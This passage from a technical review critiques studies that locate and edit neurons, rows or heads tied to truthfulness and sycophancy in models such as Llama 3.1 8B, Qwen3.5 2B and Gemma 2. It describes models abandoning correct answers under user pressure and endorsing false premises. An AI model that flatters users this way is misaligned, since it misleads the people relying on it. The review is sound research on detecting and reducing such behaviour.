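Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Li and colleagues conclude that the units encode truthfulness in general rather than anything particular to TruthfulQA. But general damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and they report no random control for these two tests and no task that doesn't depend on truth, such as rewriting a sentence in the past tense. They also find that silencing affects most categories of TruthfulQA about equally, but general damage could explain this too, since a model that can't choose among lettered answers would do badly in every category.

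OLMo 2 7B shows the clearest sign of damage. Its MMLU score fell almost to chance, and losing truthfulness alone seems unlikely to explain this, since its TriviaQA score barely changed. Perhaps silencing made the model choose only A or B, the only letters in the prompts used to select the units. It would then miss every question whose answer was C or D, and would score about 28% if it answered a little over half of the others correctly. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues do not report which letters the model chose, but it would explain why its score held up on a two-option test and not on a four-option one.

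Mistral Nemo and OLMo 2 13B show the opposite pattern. Silencing removed most or all of their advantage over chance on TriviaQA, but only 2% and 9% of it on MMLU, so these models could still recall facts and match them to letters. Unlike the MMLU instruction, the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA instructions tell the model in nearly the same words that each answer has an index, A or B, and that it must reply with only the index. The silenced units may help these two models follow that particular instruction.

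Llama 3.1 8B provides the best evidence for truth neurons. With 37 units silenced, it scored 43.31% on 790 TruthfulQA questions, which is too far below 50% to result from guessing or repeating one letter. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often common misconceptions, so a model that had lost its ability to resist them would choose them more often than not. The model could still choose between two options, since it scored 62.41% on TriviaQA with the same units silenced. If this reading is right, the 37 units help the model resist popular falsehoods, which is narrower than truthfulness in general.

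A less interesting explanation is that the altered model sometimes failed to give a valid letter. If 13% of its replies were invalid and it guessed at random on the rest, it would score 43.5%. Li and colleagues say they compared the probabilities of the two options for TriviaQA, which would rule out invalid replies, but they do not say whether they did the same for TruthfulQA.

The colour task would help decide between these readings. If Llama 3.1 8B could still pick "yellow" with the 37 units silenced when the prompt says corn is yellow, the loss on TruthfulQA could not be due to a general inability to choose letters. If its score on the colour task fell towards 25%, "truth neurons" would be the wrong name. A useful second check would be to ask the TruthfulQA questions without options and judge the model's written answers.

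The random control isn't conclusive either, because a few units affect a model far more than most do. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal would make the model useless, and found sets of 3 to 45 units. In Llama 3.2 3B, silencing four units raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 13 to 379,000. Silencing any three of the four never raised it above about 31. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. Some of those benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so the models must have stopped giving valid answers.

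Most of the units Qin and colleagues found were in the output of an MLP layer, after W_down, so they were not neurons in the usual sense. Li and colleagues' models did not collapse in this way. But silencing up to 1,000 random units had only a gradual effect in the larger models Qin and colleagues tested. A random set will almost always miss the few units that matter most, while a search based on attribution looks for influential ones. A stricter control would use units with equally high attribution scores on an unrelated task.

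### Scoring neurons by their push towards "No"

Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy. The neurons they examined are all hidden units of MLP layers. They compared prompts with false and true premises, such as "The capital of France is London, right?" and the same question with Paris in place of London. For each prompt, they took the model's score for "No" as the first word of its reply and subtracted its score for "Yes". A positive difference means the model is likely to disagree.

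They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two prompts. Let d_j be neuron j's column of W_down, and let w_No and w_Yes be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two words. The neuron's fixed push towards "No" is

c_j = (w_No − w_Yes) · d_j

and its signed importance is

I_j = c_j × (activation on the true premise − activation on the false premise)

Suppose a neuron's push is 0.5, and its activation is 1.5 on the false premise and 0.3 on the true one. The change in activation is −1.2, so its signed importance is 0.5 × −1.2 = −0.6. When the premise becomes true, the neuron's support for "No" falls by 0.6, as it should for a neuron that helps the model correct mistakes. The signed importance is zero if either the push or the change in activation is zero.

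This needs two runs of the model for each pair of prompts and no gradients, so it takes much less compute than integrated gradients. But the push is a form of direct logit attribution, so it misses a neuron's effects through later layers or normalisation. Liu and colleagues also combined the prompts by taking the root mean square of the scores, which removes their sign, so a neuron that favours "No" for true premises can rank as high as one that favours it for false ones.

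A false premise differs from a true one both in being wrong and in putting the user in conflict with the facts. Liu and colleagues repeated the search with three kinds of prompt pair, and 30 to 35 of the top 50 neurons were also in the original set. They conclude that the neurons respond both to the facts and to the pressure to agree.

### Correcting users and giving in to them

The strongest results come from Qwen3.5 2B, a small model with about 147,000 MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues tested two situations. In one, the user states a falsehood and the model should correct it. In the other, the model has already answered a question correctly, and the user asks "Are you sure?" and suggests a wrong answer.

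| Model | Intervention | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 neurons silenced | Correcting a false premise (200 prompts) | 51.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 neurons silenced | Giving in when challenged (30 questions) | 36.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 neurons doubled | Correcting a false premise (200 prompts) | 51.5% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50 neurons silenced | Giving in when challenged (30 questions) | 60% | 16.7% |
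| Qwen3 4B | 10 neurons doubled | Correcting a false premise (200 prompts) | 49% | 63% |

Silencing the neurons stopped the 2B model from abandoning its own correct answers, but it also stopped the model from correcting the user's false ones, which is another kind of sycophancy. In one example, the user suggested 48 after the model had correctly said that humans have 46 chromosomes. The unaltered model apologised and switched to 48, while the altered model kept to 46. The altered model abandoned none of its correct answers, but with only 30 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

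Liu and colleagues suggest that both effects occur because the neurons make the model less likely to agree with whatever it has just read. This helps when the user has said something false but does harm when the model's own earlier answer was right.

A simpler explanation is that silencing these neurons biases the model towards "Yes", since Liu and colleagues chose them for their effect on "No" and "Yes". A model with that bias will agree when asked whether London is the capital of France, and will say that it is sure when asked "Are you sure?". The replies they quote from the altered 2B model begin "Yes, I am absolutely sure." The same bias looks like sycophancy in the first test and firmness in the second. They could check this by changing the challenge to "Did you get that wrong?", so that "Yes" would mean giving in.

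The results from Qwen3 4B suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Silencing 50 neurons made the model give in much less often, but it replied tactfully, for instance by saying that it understood the user's confusion before standing by its answer. It never answered with a blunt "Yes, I am sure".

The effect in the 2B model also depends on combinations of neurons. The unaltered model corrected 14 of 16 false premises. It corrected 13 with the top-ranked neuron silenced, 9 with the top two silenced, and 4 with the top five silenced. Silencing the first neuron alone lost one correction and silencing the second alone lost two, but silencing both lost five. Ranking neurons one at a time relies on their effects roughly adding up, which they did not do here.

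When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on five random subsets of eight of these prompts, silencing five neurons left no corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the four corrections that remained in the full set, since nearly every subset should have contained at least one of them, and they do not explain the difference. The pattern is similar in both versions, but the exact counts at each step may depend on how they scored the replies.

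### What doubling the neurons shows

Doubling the neurons' activations is more interesting than silencing them because it improved the model's behaviour. General damage to a model can easily stop a behaviour, but it rarely makes the model better at correcting people. The rise from 51.5% to 88% in the 2B model was measured on prompts that Liu and colleagues had not used to find the neurons. In a separate check of 50 complete replies, the number of sycophantic replies fell from 16 to 1.

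In Qwen3 4B, the improvement shrank as the test became larger and more independent. Corrections rose by 32 percentage points on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, by 28 points on 50 new prompts and by 14 points on the 200 prompts from TruthfulQA. Multiplying the activations by five made the replies less coherent, which limits how much the neurons can be amplified.

All of these prompts contained false premises, so a model that always said "No" would get every one right. To show that doubling made the model better at telling truth from falsehood, Liu and colleagues would also need to test it on true premises, and they report no such test. Doubling might also make the model reject some true premises, as the neuron in the earlier example shows. Its activation is 1.5 on the false premise and 0.3 on the true one, so doubling it adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the gap in the first case and 0.5 ×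 0.3 = 0.15 in the second. This separates the two cases further, but it also makes the model slightly more likely to tell someone that Paris is not the capital of France. Whether doubling is worthwhile depends on how many true premises the model starts to reject.

They also don't report what doubling does when a user challenges a correct answer. If the neurons do make the model reconsider its answers, doubling them should make it abandon correct ones more often. Doubling them to reduce one kind of sycophancy could therefore increase the other.

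### Other models and the limits of the first word

Liu and colleagues repeated the search in nine models and silenced the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each. The table shows how many of 16 false premises each model corrected before the intervention, and how much silencing reduced the gap between "No" and "Yes".

| Model | Corrected before silencing | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 12 of 16 | −69% |
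| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 of 16 | −30% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11 of 16 | −5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16 of 16 | −48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 of 16 | −80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 of 16 | −81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 16 | −41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 of 16 | −58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15 of 16 | −69% |

The effect is generally largest in the Qwen models and almost absent in SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Silencing can shrink the gap without changing the model's answer. If "No" leads "Yes" by 10 points and silencing cuts the lead by 30%, "No" still leads by 7. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap shrank but the model still corrected all 16 premises. So the claim that ten or twenty neurons control whether a model contradicts a user holds for one small model, and the larger Qwen models show only a weaker version of the effect.

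The first word can also misrepresent the reply. With ten neurons silenced, Qwen3.5 2B answered the question about London with "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. The first word agrees with the user, but the full reply corrects the mistake. For a different behaviour, Liu and colleagues checked that the first word predicts the rest of the reply, but they report no such check for sycophancy. The fall in corrections from 51.5% to 0% may therefore overstate how often the model left a user misinformed.

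Scores for the same model also vary between measurements. Qwen3 4B corrects all 16 premises in the table above, but only 9 of 16 in the doubling experiment. The prompts or the way replies were judged may have differed. Either way, readers can't treat a model's correction score as fixed across the study.

Silencing changed how the reply about London began, but the model still stated the right answer a few words later. In Qwen3 4B, Liu and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to factual recall, and silencing 200 of them reduced the model's correct answers by at most one out of 16. Of the two abilities that make up honesty, their sycophancy neurons seem to affect the ability to express what the model knows, while its knowledge lies elsewhere or is spread too widely for this method to find.

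### Necessity and specificity in the two designs

In both studies, silencing selected units changed the model's behaviour, which has rarely happened when neurons were chosen for their predictive power. The evidence that the units are necessary is more striking for Qwen3.5 2B, where corrections disappeared altogether, than in Li and colleagues' study, which mostly found drops of 5 to 13 percentage points. But Li and colleagues compared every drop on TruthfulQA with the effect of silencing random units, while Liu and colleagues report no random control for sycophancy. Their evidence that silencing didn't simply damage the model comes from the doubling experiment, in which the behaviour changed in the opposite direction.

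Neither study shows that its neurons are specific to honesty. The test for truth neurons may measure the ability to follow a two-option prompt instead of truth. The results for the sycophancy neurons are evidence against their being specific to honesty. An honest model would both correct a false premise and stand by a correct answer, but silencing these neurons strengthened one behaviour and weakened the other.

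Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a better control for specificity in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a study of attention heads. They started with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. They also made versions without any opinion in which they swapped the labels of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's letter changes in both cases, in the first because the model follows the user's opinion and in the second because the correct answer has a new letter. They then patched activations from the original question into each version.

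In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads in the later layers affected the reply in both versions, so they help to retrieve any answer. Other heads, in earlier layers, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Silencing a few of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy but barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Without the swapped labels, the researchers could have mistaken the heads that retrieve answers for heads that cause sycophancy. Studies of truth neurons need a similar control, because units that choose letters would also matter in both versions.

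Chen and colleagues also found that the same early heads were involved when the user rejected a correct answer and named another. When the user said only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. Liu and colleagues' challenge combines that question with a wrong answer, so it may involve both mechanisms. The sycophancy test in the H-Neurons study includes no alternative answer. The two neuron studies may therefore concern different processes, even though the behaviour is called sycophancy in both.

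Researchers can also reduce side effects by giving up the idea of a small set. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, point out that setting selected neurons to zero, or multiplying them all by one factor, ignores the other jobs that each neuron does. They instead gave every MLP neuron its own factor, close to

1 + k × benefit / cost

Benefit is an estimate of how much amplifying the neuron raises the probability of the desired words, and it can be negative. Cost is an estimate of how much changing the neuron disturbs the model's predictions on general text, and k sets the overall strength of the changes. A neuron with a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 2 gets a change of 0.2k, while one with a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.5 gets 0.6k. The second neuron gets a larger change despite its smaller benefit because changing it disturbs the model's predictions on general text less.

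Wu and colleagues adjusted neurons throughout Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Li and colleagues had singled out 37 units. Using factors computed from correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, they reduced the rate of hallucination on that benchmark from 17.75% to 0.75%. The model's average score on three tests of general ability fell by only 0.06 points. The hallucination rate could have fallen partly because the model declined to answer more often, and a test on other factual questions would show how far the improvement carries over.

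## Restoring or retraining selected weights to recover honesty

Two studies changed a model's weights, which silencing and scaling leave unchanged. Shi and colleagues' method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), returns selected weights to their values before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained selected weights further to reduce sycophancy. Shi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean rows of weight matrices, and O'Brien and colleagues use it to mean coordinates of the MLP layer's input, so neither study's neurons are hidden units.

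### What fine-tuning damages

Developers often make a medical assistant by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on medical questions and answers. Shi and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects honesty, which they measured by whether a model declines questions that have no answer while still answering ordinary ones. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, the model began to invent answers to unanswerable questions.

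Shi and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model could still recognise what it didn't know and had only become worse at expressing it. They infer this from how quickly the model recovered. Training it on examples of saying "I don't know" restored much of its honesty within 60 steps.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar recovery for refusals of harmful requests. Retraining on ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Adding a fixed prefix also restored some refusals without any training. Since a fixed prefix can't teach a model about safety, the relevant information must have survived the fine-tuning. The prefix result is better evidence of this than the fast retraining, which might have taught the model a new habit of declining.

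Shi and colleagues also trained probes on the fine-tuned model's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA. The probes had a high AUROC at every layer. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning also worked on the fine-tuned model without adjustment, so fine-tuning had barely changed how the model encodes the difference between the two kinds of question.

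But the unanswerable questions in FalseQA have false premises, such as that cats have feathers. A probe could detect them by their odd combinations of words, without any information about which facts the model has learned. The probes succeed even in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing, which fits this simpler explanation. The result shows that the fine-tuned model's activations still reflect the oddness of a question about a cat's feathers, but not that they reflect which dates the model never learned. A harder test would use only ordinary questions and check whether a probe can separate the ones the model answers correctly from the ones it gets wrong.

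### Choosing the rows

HCNR begins by estimating how much each row of each weight matrix matters for honesty and for the specialist task, using 128 examples of each. The estimate relies on gradients. A weight's gradient on an example is the rate at which the loss (the model's error) changes as the weight changes. The importance score is the average of the squared gradients:

s = average of (∂L/∂w)²

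where L is the loss and w stands for the weights in the row. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 on one example and −0.3 on another. The squares are 0.01 and 0.09, so the score is 0.05. Without squaring, the two gradients would partly cancel, although the weight matters in both cases.

Scores of this type estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The argument for using them is that when a model's loss is at a minimum, a small change δ in one weight raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature of the loss, and the average squared gradient approximates h. Shi and colleagues assume that the original model is at such a minimum for the honesty examples and that fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Fine-tuning, for example, moves weights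 in whatever direction helps with the task. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking rows than for measuring the damage to each one.

A row may matter for honesty and also for the specialist task, and restoring it would then undo some of what the developer wanted. HCNR therefore ranks rows by a priority that combines the two scores:

r = s_hon × log(s_hon / s_task)

The table works this out for four invented rows, using natural logarithms.

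| Row | s_hon | s_task | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.028 |

Row A has the highest priority. Row B matters most for honesty, but its priority is zero because it matters just as much for the task. Row C matters ten times as much for honesty as for the task, but its importance to both is too small for it to rank highly.

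HCNR keeps the top half of the rows in each matrix as candidates. For each layer, it then calculates the candidates' displacement, which is the length of the change from fine-tuning divided by the length of the original weights. If the original length is 50 and the change has a length of 2, the displacement is 0.04. HCNR restores the candidates only in the 40% of layers with the largest displacement.

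Half the rows in 40% of the layers is 20% of the model's weights, or about 1.6 billion in Llama 3.1 8B. The nine or so H-Neurons that Gao and colleagues found in the same model have about 110,000 weights in total. HCNR therefore does not show that a few neurons control honesty.

A smaller edit might work nearly as well. Shi and colleagues report that honesty rises quickly and then levels off as they restore a larger share of the rows in each layer. They got the best results by restoring about 30% of the layers, and restoring more made the results worse.

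### Compensating for a mixture of old and new weights

After this step, the model has some rows from before fine-tuning and others from after it, and the two sets never worked together during training. HCNR therefore adjusts the restored weights so that each layer's output on the honesty examples comes closer to the original model's output. It tries to minimise

‖W_new X − W_orig X‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs on those examples.

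The formula for the adjustment comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method for removing weights from a network and adjusting the rest to compensate. Suppose two inputs to a unit always have the same value, and fine-tuning has raised the weight on one of them by 0.3. If the task depends on that change, the raised weight can stay as it is, and lowering the other weight by 0.3 returns the unit's output to what it was. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the formula uses their measured correlations to spread the correction over many weights.

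It is unclear how this correction fits with restoring whole rows. Each row of a matrix produces its own output, so changing a restored row cannot correct the output of a row that keeps its fine-tuned weights. The correction makes sense for weights that feed the same output, but these lie within one row. Shi and colleagues use the same index for both steps and do not explain the difference.

HCNR sets the restored rows to their values from before fine-tuning plus a correction fitted to honesty examples. It therefore partly undoes the changes from fine-tuning and partly makes a new edit, and these two parts provide different evidence about where honesty is located.

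### Results and cost

Shi and colleagues tested the repaired models on five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report two scores, F1 and the refusal gap. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the percentage of answerable ones it declines. The table gives averages over the five sets for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The other methods in the table train the whole model on "I don't know" examples, either directly or by teaching it to prefer some replies over others (DPO and ORPO).

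| Method | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Examples | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 | – | – |
| Direct training | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05 | 5,000 | 8.8 |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.00 | 5,000 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.60 | 9,000 | 31.0 |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 | 256 | 3.9 |

HCNR had the best honesty scores, used far less data and preserved almost all of the model's accuracy on HotpotQA. The results were similar for a model fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. HCNR raised F1 from 57.2 to 73.0 and the refusal gap from 34.6 to 46.2 in under four minutes, with no loss of medical accuracy. Shi and colleagues also report improvements in Qwen and Mistral models.

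F1 can rise just because a model declines more questions of every kind. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and a the share of answerable ones. If the test has equal numbers of each,

F1 = 2u / (1 + u + a)

A model that declines every question has u = a = 1 and an F1 of 0.667, much higher than the fine-tuned model's average of 0.52. One comparison method, which mixed "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data, behaved almost exactly like this on FalseQA, with an F1 of 0.671 and a refusal gap of only 2.3 points.

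HCNR has the same problem on FalseQA, where it raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.3 but reduced the refusal gap from 23.3 to 17.6. If half the questions were unanswerable, these scores imply that the repaired model declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50%, but also 71% of the answerable ones, up from 26%. It would then be more cautious but less able to tell the two apart. On the other four sets, the gap widened by 9 to 22 points, so the overall improvement is real.

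Much of what the model learned from direct training on "I don't know" examples was to decline more often. The training raised average F1 by almost 19 points after HotpotQA but widened the refusal gap by only 2 points, and after MedMCQA it narrowed the gap by 11 points. This weakens the argument based on recovery within 60 steps, which used the same kind of training, because a model may quickly learn to decline whether or not it still recognises the limits of its knowledge.

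Shi and colleagues state that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the honesty lost in fine-tuning. Readers cannot check this figure from the main results because they leave out the original model's scores. If the figure is correct, about two-thirds of the loss remains.

### Restoring random rows

Shi and colleagues also restored the same number of randomly chosen rows, with and without compensation. The table compares these versions with the full method, again using averages over the five sets of questions.

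| Rows restored | Compensation | F1 after HotpotQA | Gap after HotpotQA | F1 after MedMCQA | Gap after MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Random | No | 54.2 | 23.0 | 58.7 | 35.1 |
| Selected | No | 66.0 | 33.1 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| Selected | Yes | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

With compensation, randomly chosen rows raised F1 after HotpotQA by 13.5 points, about 65% of the full method's 20.9-point gain. After MedMCQA, the share was 64%. For the refusal gap, which a model cannot widen by declining everything, the shares were 45% after HotpotQA and 50% after MedMCQA.

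Nearly all of the gain from random rows came from compensation. Without compensation, restoring these rows added only about two points to F1, and after training on HotpotQA it worsened the refusal gap. Like Wang and Veitch's trained edits to random attention heads, compensation can improve honesty by changing parts of the model that had no special role in the damage, because it fits weights to honesty examples.

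The versions without compensation are better evidence about location, because restoring old weights adds nothing that the original model lacked. Without compensation, restoring the selected rows gave a higher F1 than restoring random ones, by 11.8 points after HotpotQA and 7.0 after MedMCQA. The refusal gap was also 7 to 10 points wider. Some parts of the model therefore matter more than others for undoing this damage, but each part compared here is a fifth of the model.

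The random control probably understates how much the choice of rows matters, because a random fifth of all the rows would include about a fifth of the selected ones, and more if the researchers drew it from the same layers. Restoring the lowest-priority rows instead would give a clearer contrast. The comparison also doesn't show whether choosing rows is necessary, since moving every weight part of the way back to its old value might work just as well. Shi and colleagues do not report that test.

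In one test, the rows were chosen without regard to the specialist task. With compensation, this version reached an F1 of 70.4 after fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 72.7 after fine-tuning on MedMCQA, close to the full method. But accuracy fell to 28.3% on HotpotQA, and from 10.3% to 9.3% on MedMCQA. Including the task in the priority formula may therefore help mainly by protecting what the model learned in fine-tuning, rather than by locating honesty more precisely.

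### Training only part of a model

O'Brien and colleagues did not return any weights to earlier values. They trained selected weights on new examples with a technique called gradient masking. In ordinary training, each step changes a weight w by subtracting its gradient g times a small learning rate η. Gradient masking multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all others:

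w ← w − η m g

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, a selected weight falls by 0.2 and the other weights don't change.

O'Brien and colleagues took this technique from *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for training models to translate and summarise. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model to find the rows of weights whose direction changed most, then went back to the original model and trained only those rows. Training 9% of the weights produced better English-to-Chinese translations than full fine-tuning, with scores of 28.7 and 22.2 respectively on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Adding rows that had barely changed made the translations worse. Even so, Xu and colleagues concluded that an approximate selection is good enough.

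### Selecting coordinates for sycophancy

O'Brien and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took questions from sites such as AskHistorians and had Google's Gemini answer two versions of each, one plain and one worded to push a false belief. One prompt contains the claim that an expert panel has identified the German Die Brücke artists as Impressionists, when they were Expressionists. The sycophantic reply agrees with the panel.

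To find where the model represents sycophancy, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They trained a probe on these features to recognise sycophantic replies, then used the autoencoder to convert the probe's weights back into a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the MLP layer's input. The "bad neurons" were the coordinates with the largest entries, which together made up 20% of the total of all entries. They were 3.2% of the coordinates in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.

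For each selected coordinate i, O'Brien and colleagues trained column i of W_up and W_gate and row i of W_down. The columns hold the weights from coordinate i to every hidden unit in the layer, and the row holds the weights from every hidden unit back to coordinate i. In Gemma 2 2B, each selected coordinate therefore affects all 9,216 of its layer's hidden units, which are what "neurons" usually means. The training changes a few weights in every neuron of the chosen layers, rather than all the weights in a few neurons, so it could alter the behaviour of thousands of neurons.

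The training examples paired prompts that pushed a false belief with replies that resisted it. The loss combined the usual prediction error with a penalty for moving the model's predictions far from those of the original model. This penalty should reduce side effects, but the published results cover only sycophancy, not the model's general abilities.

### Mixed results in both Gemma models

Three of the tests contain opinion questions about natural language processing (NLP), philosophy (PHIL) and politics (POLI). Each prompt makes the user's view clear, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches that view. A model unaffected by the user's view would be expected to match it about half the time. The table compares the original models with models trained in four ways. "Synthetic data" means training on examples whose correct answer doesn't depend on the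 user's view, and "attention heads" means training only heads linked to sycophancy. The last two columns give results for training coordinates selected either by an ordinary probe on raw activations or by the probe on autoencoder features.

| Model and test | Original | Synthetic data | Attention heads | Ordinary probe | Autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, NLP | 91.3 | 49.3 | 89.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
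| 2B, PHIL | 90.4 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 2B, POLI | 50.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| 9B, NLP | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| 9B, PHIL | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 69.6 | 60.8 |
| 9B, POLI | 74.2 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.1 |

In the 2B model, training the coordinates chosen by the autoencoder probe removed the tendency to agree with the user about language processing and philosophy, but agreement about politics rose from 50% to 80%. The 9B model changed in the same directions, with smaller reductions for language processing and philosophy. O'Brien and colleagues list politics among the tests on which sycophancy decreased, but their figures show an increase in both models.

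Repairing a general mechanism for sycophancy should not produce this pattern. If training had taught the 2B model to ignore the user's opinion, its score on politics would have stayed near 50%. A score of 50% on the other two tests is also ambiguous, because a model that always gave the same answer might also score 50%.

The other tests also gave mixed results. Both models became less likely to shift their position towards the user's, but somewhat more likely to accept delusional statements. On 53 open-ended questions, the 9B model picked the sycophantic reply in 44% of the relevant cases, up from 33%. The difference is only three questions, so it may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of improvement.

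The choice of probe made little difference. In the 2B model, the ordinary probe did about as well as the autoencoder probe on NLP and PHIL, and in the 9B model it did better on NLP and worse on PHIL. On politics, both choices raised agreement. The two probes had very different weights, so the similar results suggest that the training examples mattered more than exactly which coordinates were trained. But O'Brien and colleagues don't report how far the two sets of coordinates overlapped, and they didn't train random coordinates, which would have been the simplest way to test this.

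It is also unclear which probe detects sycophancy better. O'Brien and colleagues report accuracies of 93–100% for the autoencoder probe and 100% for the ordinary one in one passage, but about 80% and 60% in another. The probe's weights for one layer hardly changed when the researchers trained it on that layer together with different sets of other layers. This suggests the weights are stable, but the researchers did not repeat the selection on other data.

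### Random controls from attention heads

For their comparison with attention heads, O'Brien and colleagues used a method that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. Chen and colleagues did include a random control. They challenged Llama 2 13B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and used patching to find the heads that most affected whether it apologised. Disabling these heads one after another reduced apologies from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge rose much less, from 30% to about 40%, so a model that stops apologising does not necessarily give the right answer.

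Chen and colleagues then trained only the top 64 heads, about 4% of the total, on dialogues in which the model stands by correct answers and admits wrong ones. This raised the share of correct answers the model kept when challenged from 18.9% to 86.7%. Training 64 random heads instead raised it to 74.1% on average over five draws, which is 81% of the gain from training the top heads.

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) ran a similar comparison for truthfulness. They learned a scaling factor for every head and selected the 3% with the largest factors. They then trained a vector to add to each selected head's output, instead of changing the head's weights. The table shows the results of both studies. For *LoFiT*, it gives accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions.

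| Study | Model | Before training | Random heads | Selected heads | Random share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 18.9 | 74.1 | 86.7 | 81% |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 | 61% |
| Yin and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 82% |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 91% |

In every case, random heads produced most of the improvement, but selected heads did better. Selection also allows a smaller edit, since Chen and colleagues' top 32 heads did slightly better than 64 random ones, keeping 76.8% of correct answers. But the top eight kept only 37.5%, so even in this study a handful of heads was not enough.

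The type of test may affect how much the choice of heads appears to matter. Wang and Veitch found that random heads worked as well as selected ones when they judged the model's written answers, but selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Yin and colleagues used multiple-choice scores, so their selected heads might have a smaller advantage on written answers.

Training data also limits what an edit can achieve. Chen and colleagues' trained model still matched the user's view on 81% of the NLP, PHIL and POLI questions, compared with 83% before training. Training the whole model on the same dialogues did no better. The dialogues had taught the model to resist "Are you sure?" but little about how to respond when a user states an opinion at the start. This may explain why Chen and colleagues' method had almost no effect in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. O'Brien and colleagues'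 own method had an advantage there because it was trained on prompts that state a belief, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether MLP coordinates are a better target than attention heads.

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy without choosing which weights to train. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled a group of answers to each question and had the model predict how the group would answer. They rewarded answers that were more common than the group predicted. Under pressure from a user, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. They report that these results are comparable to those from training selected heads, though the method requires much more computation.

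### Important weights can be poor targets for training

The weights a model depends on most are not always the best ones to train, although selecting weights by importance is based on the assumption that they are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found an exception in super weights, which are individual weights whose removal ruins a model's predictions. Removing them from OLMo 1B made perplexity more than 3,000 times higher.

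Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in the model, which include the super weights, on four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the W_down matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%. A small low-rank change across those entire matrices raised it to about 68.7%. Training only the largest weights still reduced the loss on the training questions, so the model was memorising its examples while its general abilities collapsed.

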